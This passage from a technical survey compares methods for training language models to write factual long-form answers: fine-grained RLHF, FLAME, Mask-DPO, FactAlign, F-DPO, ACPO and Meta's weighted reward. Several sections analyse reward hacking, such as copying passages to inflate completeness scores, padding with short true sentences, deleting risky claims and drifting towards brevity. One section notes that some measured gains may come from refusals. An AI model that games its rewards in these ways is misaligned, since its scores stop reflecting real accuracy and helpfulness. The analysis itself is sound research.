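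The starting model was T5-large, fine-tuned on human-written answers to 1,000 of the questions. It then answered the remaining training and development questions. For each answer, crowdworkers from a group of 15 who had passed a qualifying task highlighted each faulty span, labeled the type of error, identified any passage sentences whose information was missing from the answer, and rewrote the answer to fix these problems.

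Of the spans the workers marked, 76% had errors of relevance, repetition or incoherence and 24% had factual errors. The 24% probably understates how often the model was wrong, because the workers did not check a span for truth if they had already marked it as irrelevant or repetitive. Three quarters of the answers left out something that the passages contained.

When two workers annotated the same answer, they seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended. But 92% of the time they agreed on whether a sentence contained a factual error, and 83% of the time they agreed on whether a sub-sentence contained a relevance error. Wu and colleagues chose the segment sizes for this reason.

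The same workers also compared whole answers in pairs, which provided the data for a conventional preference reward. Both kinds of annotation took about six minutes per question, compared with 15 minutes to write a reference answer. The preference model predicted the workers' choices only 57.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The completeness model ranked 70.9% of its pairs correctly, and the relevance model classified 69.6% of sub-sentences correctly. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, so more than one in five gets a factuality reward with the wrong sign.

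### Human ratings

Wu and colleagues compared their model with three others. The first was the starting model, and the second was T5-large fine-tuned on human-written answers to all the training questions. The third, Preference RLHF, was also trained from the starting model with PPO, but received a single preference reward at the end of each answer.

Workers then marked errors in answers to 200 test questions. The fine-grained model made the fewest factual errors of the four. Preference RLHF also made far fewer factual errors than the starting model, but its answers were more irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent than before training. The fine-grained model avoided that decline but improved little, if at all, on the starting model's relevance, repetition and coherence. Its answers were more complete than those of Preference RLHF in 19.5% of comparisons and less complete in 9.5%, with ties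 in the rest. They were more complete than those of the model trained on all the human-written answers in 22.0% of comparisons and less complete in 17.0%.

The result for overall quality is weaker. Across 200 examples, workers rated the fine-grained answer better than the Preference RLHF answer in 61 (30.5%) and worse in 49 (24.5%), and called the other 90 (45%) a tie. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least that large would occur by chance nearly 30% of the time. Still, the fine-grained model did no worse on the one judgment that Preference RLHF had trained for directly.

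This comparison can't isolate the effect of placing rewards inside the answer, because the two models also learned from different human labels. Another experiment in the same paper, in which Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write less toxic text using an automatic toxicity score, comes closer to isolating it. One version received a reward for the whole text, and the other received a reward after each sentence equal to the change in toxicity from that sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the whole-text reward apart from a constant, so the two versions differed mainly in where the reward arrived. The researchers sampled four continuations per prompt and recorded the most toxic. The average score of that continuation was 0.192 for the untrained model, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. They tuned each version's settings separately, which may account for some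 of the difference.

### Which rewards pull against each other

Wu and colleagues next changed the weight on relevance while keeping the other two weights fixed, and then removed the reward models one at a time. The percentages in the table are the shares of sub-sentences and sentences that the reward models accepted.

| | Relevant | Factual | Completeness score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
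| **Test questions** | | | | |
| Relevance weight 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 | 75 |
| Relevance weight 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 | 99 |
| Relevance weight 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 | 110 |
| **Development questions** | | | | |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.266 | 102 |
| No relevance reward | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.742 | 179 |
| No factuality reward | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.177 | 78 |
| No completeness reward | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.123 | 94 |

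These scores come from the reward models used in training, so they aren't independent evidence of quality. Wu and colleagues also read 30 sets of answers from the three weight settings, and 24 sets fitted the pattern in the table.

A higher weight on relevance made answers shorter but also less factual, because they included less background information copied from the passages. Copied text is nearly always consistent with the passages. More than 80% of the factual errors that workers marked were in direct answers to the question, where the model had to pick out the right name or date. Adding background therefore raises the share of factual sentences without correcting the answer itself, much as padding raises factual precision.

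Without the factuality reward, the model answered directly and stopped using the passages. When asked how much it cost to raise the *Costa Concordia*, the cruise ship that capsized off Italy in 2012, it answered about $2 billion. In the passage, that was the cost of the whole disaster, including compensating victims and scrapping the ship.

Without the relevance reward, answers grew to an average of 179 tokens, close to the 200-token limit, because the model copied long stretches of the passages. Its answer about the ship gave the $2 billion figure twice. The completeness score almost tripled, but overlap with the human-written reference answers, measured by ROUGE, fell from 44.3 to 38.5. The relevance reward had been limiting this reward hacking of the completeness model.

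Removing the completeness reward had a milder effect. Answers were concise and mostly factual but left out relevant information.

Relevance therefore conflicted with both of the other rewards, while factuality and completeness were compatible. That compatibility probably depends on the model having passages it can safely copy. A model that writes from memory has no such text, so asking it for more detail is likely to make it less accurate.

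### How localized credit can be gamed

When each sentence gets a separate reward, an error in one doesn't reduce the reward for the true sentences around it. For factuality, an answer with 19 true sentences and one false one receives 19 rewards of +0.5 and one of −0.5, whereas an all-or-nothing score would give it zero. The model therefore has much less reason to keep its answers short to avoid an error.

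It can still gain by leaving things out. Deleting a false sentence replaces −0.5 with 0. Correcting it would earn +0.5, but only if the model can find the right fact. If a sentence has a probability q of being true, its expected factuality reward is

$$0.5\,q - 0.5\,(1-q) = 0.5\,(2q - 1)$$

If factuality is the only reward, the model should drop any sentence that is more likely to be false than true, even if it addresses what the user asked about. A completeness reward penalizes that omission. The whole example sentence also shares one label, so deleting it to remove the false death toll removes the true statements about the 13,000 houses and Old St Paul's too.

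In Wu and colleagues' design, the relevance reward also discourages deletion, because it rewards every relevant sub-sentence, whether or not it is true. A false sentence with two relevant sub-sentences receives −0.5 + 0.6 = +0.1 before the completeness score and the KL penalty, so deleting it would lower the reward. This may be why removing the completeness reward shortened answers only from 102 to 94.

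Adding up rewards by sentence also lets a model raise its score without improving its answer. A true but irrelevant sentence without a comma earns 0.5 − 0.3 = +0.2, so padding increases the total reward as long as it comes in short, simple sentences. Three false claims in one sentence are penalized no more than one, while three true claims earn more when split into three sentences. Wu and colleagues don't report their model exploiting sentence boundaries in this way, but their formula rewards it. Averaging the scores over sentences would remove the bonus for length, though true padding would still reduce the effect of any errors on the average.

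### Smaller segments in FoRAG

Cai, Sun and colleagues (2024) measured how much segment size matters in *FoRAG*. They trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write answers of several hundred tokens from web search results, then trained it further with PPO on a factuality reward. One version used a single factuality label for each answer, another used a label for each sentence, and a third split every sentence into claims, checked each claim and combined the results into a sentence score. GPT-4 then judged the trained models' answers.

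| Factuality reward | Factual answers, Chinese | Factual answers, English | Helpful answers, Chinese | Helpful answers, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8% | 79.8% | 86.7% | 95.6% |
| Whole answer | 75.6% | 84.9% | 86.2% | 95.6% |
| Each sentence | 80.7% | 87.9% | 85.9% | 96.0% |
| Claims, combined by sentence | 82.2% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 96.0% |

Rewarding each sentence instead of the whole answer made 20 more of the 398 Chinese answers factual, and 8 more of the 272 English ones. Rewarding each claim added only another 6 Chinese and 3 English answers. Differences that small mean little, since GPT-4's verdicts on whole Chinese answers matched human verdicts only 77% of the time. Two people matched each other even less often, at 69.5%. Rewarding claims also took about 68% more training time than giving the whole answer a single reward.

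The reward gave the model an incentive to delete risky sentences and no credit for helpfulness or completeness. Even so, helpfulness hardly changed and the answers didn't get shorter, possibly because the KL penalty kept the model close to its original way of writing.

Cai and colleagues also tried reward models that score every token, and these did worse than models that score whole segments. They suspect overfitting.

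### Weighting each fact by the reliability of its check

GRPO has no value model to assign credit to different parts of an answer, so it needs another way to use local rewards. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) describes several, including SPO, which divides an answer into segments and gives each its own advantage. In *FARCA*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2026) go further and adjust the advantage of the particular tokens that state a fact, while allowing for verifier errors.

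FARCA works on the reasoning a model writes before a short final answer. GPT-4o splits the reasoning into facts and records which tokens each one came from. A verifier compares each fact with the supplied documents and produces a score r between −1 (contradicted) and +1 (supported). FARCA then deletes the evidence sentence most similar to the fact and runs the verifier again. If the score changes by a large amount Δ, the verdict depended on that evidence. If it barely changes, the verifier may have been reacting to wording or irrelevant text. In a pilot study with three verifiers, the verdicts whose scores changed most were the ones human annotators most often found correct.

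The change determines a reliability weight w, which then mixes the answer's ordinary GRPO advantage A with a correction for the fact:

$$w = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\Delta - 0.16}{0.2}\right), \qquad \bar{A} = (1-w)\,A + w\,r\,|A|$$

Answer B about the Great Fire, with one wrong claim in 20, had an advantage of +1.36 under the equal-weight sum. Suppose the verifier scores the wrong claim at −0.9. With a reliability weight of 0.8, the claim's tokens get an advantage of about −0.71, so training suppresses the error and still reinforces the rest of the answer. If deleting the evidence doesn't change the verifier's score, the weight drops to its minimum of 0.31 and the advantage is about +0.56. Training then still makes the error more likely, but less strongly than under the equal-weight sum.

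This protects true claims that the verifier rejects for bad reasons, but it also protects some fabrications. If the documents contain nothing about a fabricated detail, deleting a sentence from them won't change the verdict, so the detail gets the minimum weight, just as a true but obscure claim would.

The formula would also favour irrelevant facts if it were applied unchanged to long-form answers. Answer D consisted of true claims about Wren's career and had an advantage of −1.27. With r = 1 and w = 0.8, each of those claims would get +0.76, so training would make them more likely even though the answer ranked last in its group. This problem matters less in FARCA's setting, where a separate reward checks the final answer.

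Xie and colleagues tested the method on short-answer questions and mathematics, using models of about 3 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-3B averaged 25.4 over four hallucination benchmarks with FARCA, and 23.2 with GRPO on the same training data without factual rewards. The average fell to 24.4 when they spread each fact's credit over its whole sentence, and by about as much when they treated every verdict as fully reliable. Each refinement therefore added about one point, but they did not test either on long-form answers in these experiments.

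### A gate on each segment

*Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (Chai, Liao and colleagues, 2026) applied a gate to each segment separately. Its agent searches the web and estimates the probability of future events. Each segment is a stage of research that ends when the agent records its evidence and current estimate, clears the raw search results and starts on the next line of enquiry.

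A language model grades each stage on up to five aspects, such as the reliability of the evidence and the basis for the probabilities, and the average is a quality score U between 0 and 1. The gate G is 0 if the stage contains a serious violation, such as a fabricated fact or an invalid probability, and 1 otherwise. The reward is

$$r = G\,U - (1 - G)$$

A stage that passes earns U, and one that fails earns −1, no matter how good the rest of it is. The gates described earlier gave a failed answer zero, the same as an honest answer with no merit, but here a failure always scores at least one point below a pass.

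Whether a failed stage earns 0 or −1 affects how much risk is worth taking. Suppose a cautious stage always passes with a quality of 0.4, while an ambitious one scores 0.8 but may include a fabrication. If failure earned 0, the ambitious stage would have the higher expected reward as long as its risk of failure was below 50%. With −1 for failure, that limit drops to about 22%. The grader's mistakes also have a larger effect, since wrongly failing a stage of quality 0.8 lowers its reward by 1.8 instead of 0.8. But because each stage has its own gate, a violation in one does not affect the others' rewards.

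Chai and colleagues also trained agents with the same grading criteria but a single reward for the whole research process. They measured forecasts by the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. With PPO, the single reward barely changed the score on the ForecastBench benchmark, from 0.198 to 0.197, while separate rewards for each stage lowered it from 0.192 to 0.151. With GRPO, the improvement was about the same either way, from 0.198 to 0.179 with a single reward and from 0.192 to 0.176 with separate rewards. The agents with separate rewards also managed their search results differently and had extra fine-tuning beforehand, so the larger gain under PPO can't be attributed to the rewards alone. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the gate.

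## FLAME and other methods that combine the two aims in preference pairs

With direct preference optimization (DPO), developers combine truth and quality when they choose which answer of a pair to label as better. The two aims can rank answers very differently, as the four answers about the Great Fire show. The careless answer C ranks first for quality, followed by B, the short answer A and the off-topic answer D. For factual precision, A and D tie for first, B is third and C is last.

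### Pairs ranked by factuality alone

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, ranked answers by factuality alone. They had the 7-billion-parameter Llama-1 write ten short biographies of each of 296 people and six answers to each of 900 medical questions, and measured the precision of every answer with FActScore. Any two answers to the same prompt became a pair, with the more precise one as the chosen answer, so ten biographies of one person gave up to 45 pairs. They also tried a version that needs no reference documents. They turned each claim into a question, asked the model that question 20 times and used the share of matching replies to estimate how likely the claim was to be true.

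After Llama-2 was trained on the FActScore pairs, the average number of correct facts in its biographies rose from 12.2 to 17.1, and the number of incorrect facts fell from 5.2 to 2.0. Its medical answers improved less, with correct facts rising from 11.8 to 12.5 and incorrect facts falling from 6.8 to 3.5. People who checked Llama-1's biographies against Wikipedia also found that the share of correct facts rose, from 58% to 85%.

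Training also changed the writing. GPT-4 rated the trained model's answers as less conversational in 31 of 40 comparisons for Llama-1 and 21 of 32 for Llama-2, and some biographies no longer followed chronological order. The labels did not reward either quality. In the fire example, labels based only on factuality would rank both A and D above B, so training would favour an essay on Wren's career over a nearly perfect answer to the question. Tian and colleagues left open how best to combine their rankings with ordinary preference rewards.

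### How FLAME builds its pairs

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) combined the two aims by keeping two sets of preference pairs and limiting the factuality pairs to requests that call for facts. They first fine-tuned their model, Llama-2 70B, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers.

1. The fine-tuned model sorts the instructions by whether answering them takes factual knowledge from Wikipedia. A request for a brief history of coffee does, and a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon doesn't. About a third of the original 3,200 counted as fact-based.
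2. For each of 20,000 further instructions of every kind, the model writes four answers and grades them from 1 to 5 for quality. The answer with the highest grade becomes the chosen one and the answer with the lowest becomes the rejected one. This gave 18,454 instruction-following pairs.
3. For the fact-based instructions only, a verifier checks the claims in the same four answers against Wikipedia passages. The most precise answer becomes the chosen one and the least precise becomes the rejected one, unless their quality grades differ by more than 0.5. This gave 3,315 factuality pairs.
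4. DPO trains the model on both sets, sampling uniformly between them.

The limit of 0.5 stops a factuality pair from teaching the model to write much worse answers, but it can do so by removing the pair. If the quality scores for the fire answers are rescaled to match FLAME's, A and C are 2.8 points apart, and D and C are 3.6 apart, so FLAME would discard either pair. It would keep only the instruction-following pair, in which the careless C is preferred to the off-topic D.

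Lin and colleagues also tried comparing all the answers with each other, ignoring differences in precision below 0.2. In the fire example, that leaves one factuality pair, B over C, the one a careful reader would want. They also tried a weighted sum, pairing the answers with the highest and lowest values of the quality grade plus five times the precision, which gives B over D. Both variants produced more factuality pairs, but neither made the trained model noticeably more factual, and its win rate was 1.0 to 1.6 points lower.

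The verifier may have limited how well any selection rule could work. When Lin and colleagues ranked answers by the number of errors the verifier found, the ranking had a Kendall correlation of only 0.34 (1 is perfect agreement) with one based on human annotations.

FLAME also changes the fine-tuning that comes before DPO. For fact-based instructions, it replaces the human-written answers with answers from the original pre-trained model. A pilot study on biographies with Llama-2 7B motivated this change. The model's precision was 39.1% unaided and 55.4% with access to retrieved documents. But when Lin and colleagues trained the model with the better biographies as the chosen answers and the unaided ones as the rejected answers, its unaided precision fell to 23.5%. When both answers came from the unaided model and FActScore picked the better one, precision rose to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues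 attribute the drop to imitating well-informed answers, which they say encourages a model to state details it doesn't know.

### What each set of pairs did

Lin and colleagues measured quality on 805 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark on which a GPT-4 model compares two systems' answers. They compared each model with the one trained only on instruction-following pairs, whose own win rate is 50% by definition. They measured factual precision on 183 biographies, the 241 fact-based instructions in AlpacaEval, and 141 instructions from the FAVA collection. Each cell in the last three columns gives the precision, followed by the average numbers of supported and unsupported claims.

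| Training | Win rate | AlpacaEval, fact-based | Biographies | FAVA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-Chat 70B, for comparison | 66.2% | 39.3% (22.3 / 36.4) | 33.2% (23.4 / 43.6) | 47.5% (28.0 / 31.3) |
| **Fine-tuned on human answers** | | | | |
| No DPO | 27.1% | 38.6% (16.7 / 29.0) | 44.7% (21.1 / 26.8) | 54.4% (21.2 / 25.8) |
| Instruction pairs | 50.0% | 41.6% (22.9 / 34.6) | 42.3% (24.6 / 35.0) | 52.9% (28.1 / 26.8) |
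| Factuality pairs | 40.8% | 48.2% (17.5 / 19.0) | 47.1% (19.8 / 23.9) | 57.9% (20.0 / 15.9) |
| Both | 51.7% | 45.0% (23.1 / 28.7) | 44.9% (23.7 / 30.3) | 56.4% (27.1 / 23.3) |
| **Fine-tuned FLAME's way** | | | | |
| No DPO | 29.1% | 41.4% (18.3 / 27.7) | 49.5% (19.9 / 19.5) | 54.2% (19.3 / 22.4) |
| Instruction pairs | 50.4% | 43.9% (21.6 / 28.8) | 46.3% (24.0 / 28.7) | 55.0% (25.4 / 22.0) |
| Both | 51.2% | 48.7% (24.1 / 25.5) | 47.9% (25.9 / 28.5) | 58.9% (29.0 / 22.2) |

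Lin and colleagues conclude that pursuing either aim alone can come at the expense of the other. With instruction pairs alone, biographies grew from about 48 claims to 60, and most of the added claims were unsupported. With factuality pairs alone, they shrank to about 44 claims, and the win rate was 40.8%. These drawbacks are milder than they sound, because instruction pairs raised precision on the fact-based AlpacaEval questions, and the win rate with factuality pairs, though lower than with instruction pairs, was still far higher than without DPO.

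Training on both sets kept the full win rate, since 51.7% is within sampling error of 50% on 805 instructions, but only part of the factuality gain. Relative to the model trained on instruction pairs alone, it achieved a little over half of the improvement that factuality pairs brought on biographies and fact-based AlpacaEval questions, and about 70% of it on FAVA.

The full method raised precision on biographies from 42.3% with ordinary training to 47.9%, but the new fine-tuning followed by training on instruction pairs alone produced 4 of those 5.6 points. On the other two sets, the factuality pairs contributed more than the fine-tuning did.

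Sorting the instructions also mattered. When Lin and colleagues built factuality pairs for every instruction, precision on biographies rose by about 2 points, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%. A factuality pair for the story about the pig presumably teaches the model not to invent things even when the user asked it to. Sorting individual sentences, with a filter meant to exempt phrases such as "Of course" from checking, lowered precision to 42.9%, probably because the model that did the sorting made too many mistakes.

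### Labels for sentences as well as answers

Training on a preference pair treats each answer as a whole, so it also rewards the false sentences in the chosen answer and penalizes the true ones in the rejected answer. If B is chosen over C, training promotes B's one wrong claim and suppresses C's 18 supported claims along with its 12 unsupported ones. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mask-DPO* that the DPO loss makes this easy to fix, because the log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its sentences. Their method leaves the incorrect sentences in the chosen answer and the correct ones in the rejected answer out of that sum.

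Before training, 49.2% of Llama-3.1-8B's sentences on the test questions were correct. Ordinary DPO on factuality pairs raised this to 68.4%, and the masked version raised it to 77.5%. The same program judged these sentences and labelled the training pairs. On FActScore, which was not used in training, the advantage of masking was smaller, at 25.6% against 23.4% for ordinary DPO.

*FactAlign* uses labels at both levels and brings in the preference side as extra data. It builds on Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which needs only a label of good or bad for each answer and no pairs. An answer counts as good if its F1@100 exceeds 0.75, and a sentence counts as good only if the verifier supports every claim in it. The loss adds the two levels together:

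$$L = L_{\text{answer}} + 2\,L_{\text{sentence}}$$

The answer-level term also includes a set of preference data covering many kinds of request, to keep the model helpful. The next table shows the results before and after training. MT-Bench measures helpfulness by having GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10.

| | F1@100 | Precision | Claims per answer | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 66.8 → 135.1 | 4.41 → 5.70 |
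| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 81.5 → 106.7 | 6.58 → 6.63 |
| Llama-3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 121.5 → 132.6 | 7.38 → 7.44 |

Helpfulness rose for all three models, but only Gemma's gain was large. Gemma had not had preference training, so the general data probably account for much of that gain. Most of Gemma's improvement in F1 came from writing twice as many claims at nearly the same precision. By these averages, the number of unsupported claims per answer also rose, from about 15 to about 28. Longer answers were appropriate for the test prompts, which ask for as much detail as possible, but a user with a simple question would get the extra errors too.

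After one round of training, Gemma reached an F1 of 77.1 with the full method, 73.1 without the sentence labels, and 68.9 without the factuality data. Without the general preference data, the model overfitted and often repeated itself, which lowered its F1 to 61.3, slightly below that of the untrained model. The general data therefore improved factuality as well as helpfulness.

### Flipped labels and a margin

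FLAME leaves a preference pair alone even when its chosen answer is the less accurate one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, swap the labels in such cases. Their method, F-DPO, gives each answer a label h, which is 0 if a judge finds it factual and 1 if it contains any fault. If the chosen answer has h = 1 and the rejected one has h = 0, the two trade places. The loss then becomes

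$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)$$

Here m is the difference between the two log-ratios in the ordinary DPO loss, and it measures how far training has separated the answers. Δh is 1 if only the rejected answer is faulty. If both answers have the same label, Δh is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

Chaduvula and colleagues recommend λ = 100. With β = 0.1, the value FLAME uses, the margin at most doubles the strength of the first update on a pair. Its main effect comes later, as the two answers separate. Ordinary DPO's updates weaken to about a quarter of their initial strength by m = 20, but with the margin they stay at nearly full strength until m approaches 100.

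The rule puts factuality first and uses preference only to break ties. Because h is all-or-nothing, it has the same weakness as G in the sums above. B has one error and C has twelve unsupported claims, so both get h = 1, and the pair keeps its original preference for C. A and D would each beat B, with the margin added. The judge is also instructed to fail an answer that is vague or omits critical facts, so D might fail too.

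Chaduvula and colleagues trained seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters on 45,000 pairs, some of which contained errors planted by a language model. GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers in the pairs and later graded the trained models' answers, counting any with a factuality grade below 5 out of 10 as hallucinated.

On held-out prompts from the same source, Qwen3-8B's hallucination rate was 42.4% before training, 30.2% after ordinary DPO and 8.4% after F-DPO. For Qwen2.5-14B, the rates were 7.2%, 8.0% and 0.8%. Flipping alone lowered its rate to 3.6%, and the margin alone lowered it to 3.2%. Gemma-2-2B was an exception, as its rate rose from 9.8% before training to 11.6% after F-DPO. Helpfulness grades rose for all seven models.

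Those gains hardly appear on AlpacaEval. No model's average factuality grade moved by more than 0.16 points on the ten-point scale, and Qwen3-8B, which had improved so much on the held-out prompts, got slightly worse in both factuality and helpfulness. Most models already hallucinated on 2% or less of the AlpacaEval prompts, so they had little room to improve. Helpfulness held up for most models, but since factuality barely changed, that isn't strong evidence that training can improve factuality without reducing helpfulness.

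Some of F-DPO's improvement in factuality grades on held-out prompts may also reflect more refusals rather than more accurate answers. In one published example, a prompt asked for help with breaking encryption. The model trained with ordinary DPO complied and got a factuality grade of 1, while the F-DPO model refused and got a 9. The multiple-choice test on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, doesn't rely on GPT-4o-mini and gives F-DPO better support. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%. But picking a true option is a different skill from writing a long answer without errors.

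### How pairs teach brevity

Choosing answers by precision tends to favour short ones, even when their claims are no more likely to be true. Suppose every claim has a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, and a pair consists of an answer with five claims and one with 20. The short answer has the higher precision in about 50% of pairs and the long one in about 22%, with ties in the rest. If ties are dropped, the short answer is chosen in 69% of the remaining pairs. The bias shrinks as accuracy falls and disappears at 50% accuracy. Min and colleagues found that precision declines towards the end of long answers, which would add to the bias.

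DPO can easily pick up a pattern like this because every pair shows the answers' length but not their accuracy. For example, when Gu and colleagues tested their model on biographies, which it had not trained on, the average number of incorrect facts fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but correct facts also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2. Precision rose by 9 points, while readers got about a quarter less correct information. This loss of correct facts isn't inevitable. Tian and colleagues' Llama-2 biographies gained correct facts, and FLAME's answers to fact-based requests became only a little shorter, mainly by leaving out false claims.

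*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence on length. Its method, ACPO, judges truth by agreement among the model's own answers, without a verifier. The model answers each question 30 times, and a small program groups sentences with similar meanings. An answer gains a point for each sentence that matches at least one other and loses a point for each that matches none. The answers with the highest and lowest totals form the preference pair. A false claim that the model repeats in most of its answers would also earn points. The pairs include no separate score for quality.

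Because the points are summed, the highest-scoring length depends on the model. Phi-3's sentences often matched no others, so longer answers tended to lose points, and its chosen answers were on average 6% shorter than the rejected ones. Llama-3's sentences agreed more often, and its chosen answers were 5% longer. Training magnified these differences. On biographies, Phi-3's precision rose from 41.7% to 51.8%, but the number of claims fell by 24%. Llama-3's precision rose from 55.9% to 58.0%, and it made 11% more claims.

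Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues paired the five highest-scoring answers with the five lowest-scoring ones, then replaced one or two of the rejected answers with others picked for their length.

| | Chosen / rejected length | LongFact: precision, claims | Biographies: precision, claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-3** | | | |
| Top five against bottom five | 287 / 295 | 85.1%, 72.5 | 49.4%, 64.3 |
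| One rejected answer replaced | 287 / 285 | 85.4%, 75.6 | 50.5%, 65.4 |
| Two replaced | 287 / 279 | 84.9%, 75.2 | 50.6%, 67.1 |
| **Llama-3** | | | |
| Top five against bottom five | 466 / 449 | 79.6%, 150.6 | 57.3%, 83.2 |
| One rejected answer replaced | 466 / 461 | 80.2%, 140.2 | 58.2%, 73.9 |
| Two replaced | 466 / 468 | 81.4%, 127.8 | 59.7%, 68.0 |

Adjusting the lengths moved the number of claims in the expected direction for both models, and precision held steady or improved. The effect was small for Phi-3, whose untrained version made 90 claims per LongFact answer, while the trained one made only about 75 even when the chosen answers were slightly longer than the rejected ones. Matching lengths therefore removes one incentive to write less, but the penalty for sentences that the model can't reproduce is still an incentive to do so. The average lengths could also match even if the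 chosen and rejected answers in many individual pairs differed greatly in length.

DPO can also make answers much shorter without making them more accurate. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues trained Phi-3 on pairs in which the shortest answer was always preferred and a random one rejected. The model then wrote biographies with 10.6 claims instead of 88, but its precision was 42.8%, about the same as before training.

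### What fixed pairs cannot do

With preference pairs, the developer sets the balance between truth and quality when choosing the data. The FactAlign experiments adjusted this balance by labelling some training examples by precision and others by recall. Using more precision-labelled examples made the trained model more precise but less complete. But each balance requires its own dataset and training run, because a fixed set of pairs doesn't change during training, whereas the constrained method described earlier automatically raises the weight on precision if precision falls.

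Fixed pairs also can't correct habits that appear during training. Suppose a model learns from B over C and starts padding its answers with true trivia. The original samples contained little of that, so no pair penalizes it. A reward computed on fresh answers could at least detect the change, if its quality score penalizes padding. The DPO baseline in Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' experiments, for instance, ended with a win rate of only 37.8%.

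The usual remedy is to repeat the process with newly sampled answers. *FactAlign* reports that more than one training pass over the same data made results worse, while three rounds with new answers raised Gemma's F1 from 77.1 to 86.5. Each round also used new prompts, so the new answers may not explain the whole gain.

The new answers must also come from the model in training. In Gu and colleagues' tests, only 59.4% of sentences were correct after training on pairs written by a different model, compared with 77.5% after training on the model's own. When they gave the model a reference document for the chosen answers but not for the rejected ones, the share fell to 39.4%, well below its level before training. Lin and colleagues' pilot study found a similar drop.

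New samples don't help if the score used to rank them doesn't track accuracy. Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues ran a second round of ACPO on Phi-3. The model's biographies became more consistent, with ACPO's average agreement score rising from 1.3 to 2.3, but their precision fell from 51.8% to 48.2%. The researchers suspect overfitting, since the first round had already made 25 passes over the data.

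## Meta's weighted sum of precision, detail and relevance

Chen and colleagues, who work at Meta, score answers as the model writes them instead of collecting pairs beforehand. They published the method in August 2025 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2026. They started from a weakness of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. On six sets of factual questions, DeepSeek-R1's factual precision averaged 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, its counterpart without the reasoning step. QwQ-32B was 13 points less precise than Qwen 2.5 32B, yet GPT-4o preferred QwQ's answers 68.0% of the time. Training on GPT-4o's preferences alone would have pushed a model towards the less accurate answers.

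### The three terms

The model has to put its reasoning and its answer between separate markers, and gets −1 if it doesn't. Otherwise the reward for answer y is

$$R(y) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu\,\mathbb{1}(y \succ y_{\text{ref}})$$

F is the number of supported claims in the answer y, and T is the total number of claims in y. The indicator 𝟙 equals 1 if a judge prefers y to a reference answer and 0 otherwise. λ and μ are fixed weights.

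The precision term, F/(T+1), penalizes unsupported claims. The detail term, log(1+F), is meant to discourage very short answers, and its logarithm makes each further claim add less than the one before. Neither term depends on the question, so a model can score well with correct facts that don't answer it, as one of Chen and colleagues' early models did. Asked "Who is Leon Wildes?", it wrote that he was an immigration attorney, added that details of his work weren't readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. (Wildes is best known for defending John Lennon against deportation.) The relevance term is meant to reduce the reward for such answers.

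The judge for that term is the base model, as it was before this training. It writes its own answer, then judges whether the new answer is better. Chen and colleagues prompt it to ignore length and not to check facts. This avoids penalizing an error twice, but an invented detail can help an answer win if it makes the answer more appealing. They chose this judge because it directly tests whether training has made the answers worse, and because they don't have to run another model.

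### What winning the comparison is worth

In an answer with 20 claims, each unsupported claim lowers the reward by 1/21, or about 0.048. Chen and colleagues set μ to 0.1, so winning the comparison offsets two unsupported claims (0.095) but not three (0.143). A win offsets more unsupported claims in longer answers. It offsets four in a 40-claim answer, but not even one in a five-claim answer, where each lowers the reward by 0.167. Because their version of GRPO doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, the same trade-offs apply to the advantages.

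The next table shows the reward for each of the four answers about the Great Fire, assuming that B and C beat the base model's answer and A and D don't.

| | A: short and true | B: full, one error | C: full, careless | D: true, off topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision term only | 0.833 | 0.905 | 0.581 | **0.962** |
| With relevance, μ = 0.1 | 0.833 | **1.005** | 0.681 | 0.962 |
| With relevance and detail, λ = 0.01 | 0.851 | **1.035** | 0.710 | 0.994 |
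| With relevance and detail, λ = 0.1 | 1.013 | **1.304** | 0.975 | 1.287 |

A has perfect precision but scores lower than B because of the 1 in the denominator. Chen and colleagues added the 1 to avoid dividing by zero, but it also rewards length, since one true claim scores 0.50 and twenty true claims score 0.95.

The relevance term moves B ahead of D. Without a detail term, D could never match B's score, because its precision term stays below 1 however many true claims about Wren it contains. With λ = 0.01, D would need 93 true claims to overtake B. With λ = 0.1, it would need 29, four more than it has.

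B wins partly because nearly everything in it is true. The relevance term does much less to discourage off-topic answers when the model knows little about the subject. Suppose the model can write either 30 true claims about immigration law or 30 claims about Leon Wildes, of which 15 are true. The off-topic answer scores 0.97, while the answer about Wildes scores 0.58 even after winning its comparison. At μ = 0.1, relevance determines which answer scores higher only when their precision terms differ by less than 0.1.

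### Checking answers fast enough to train on them

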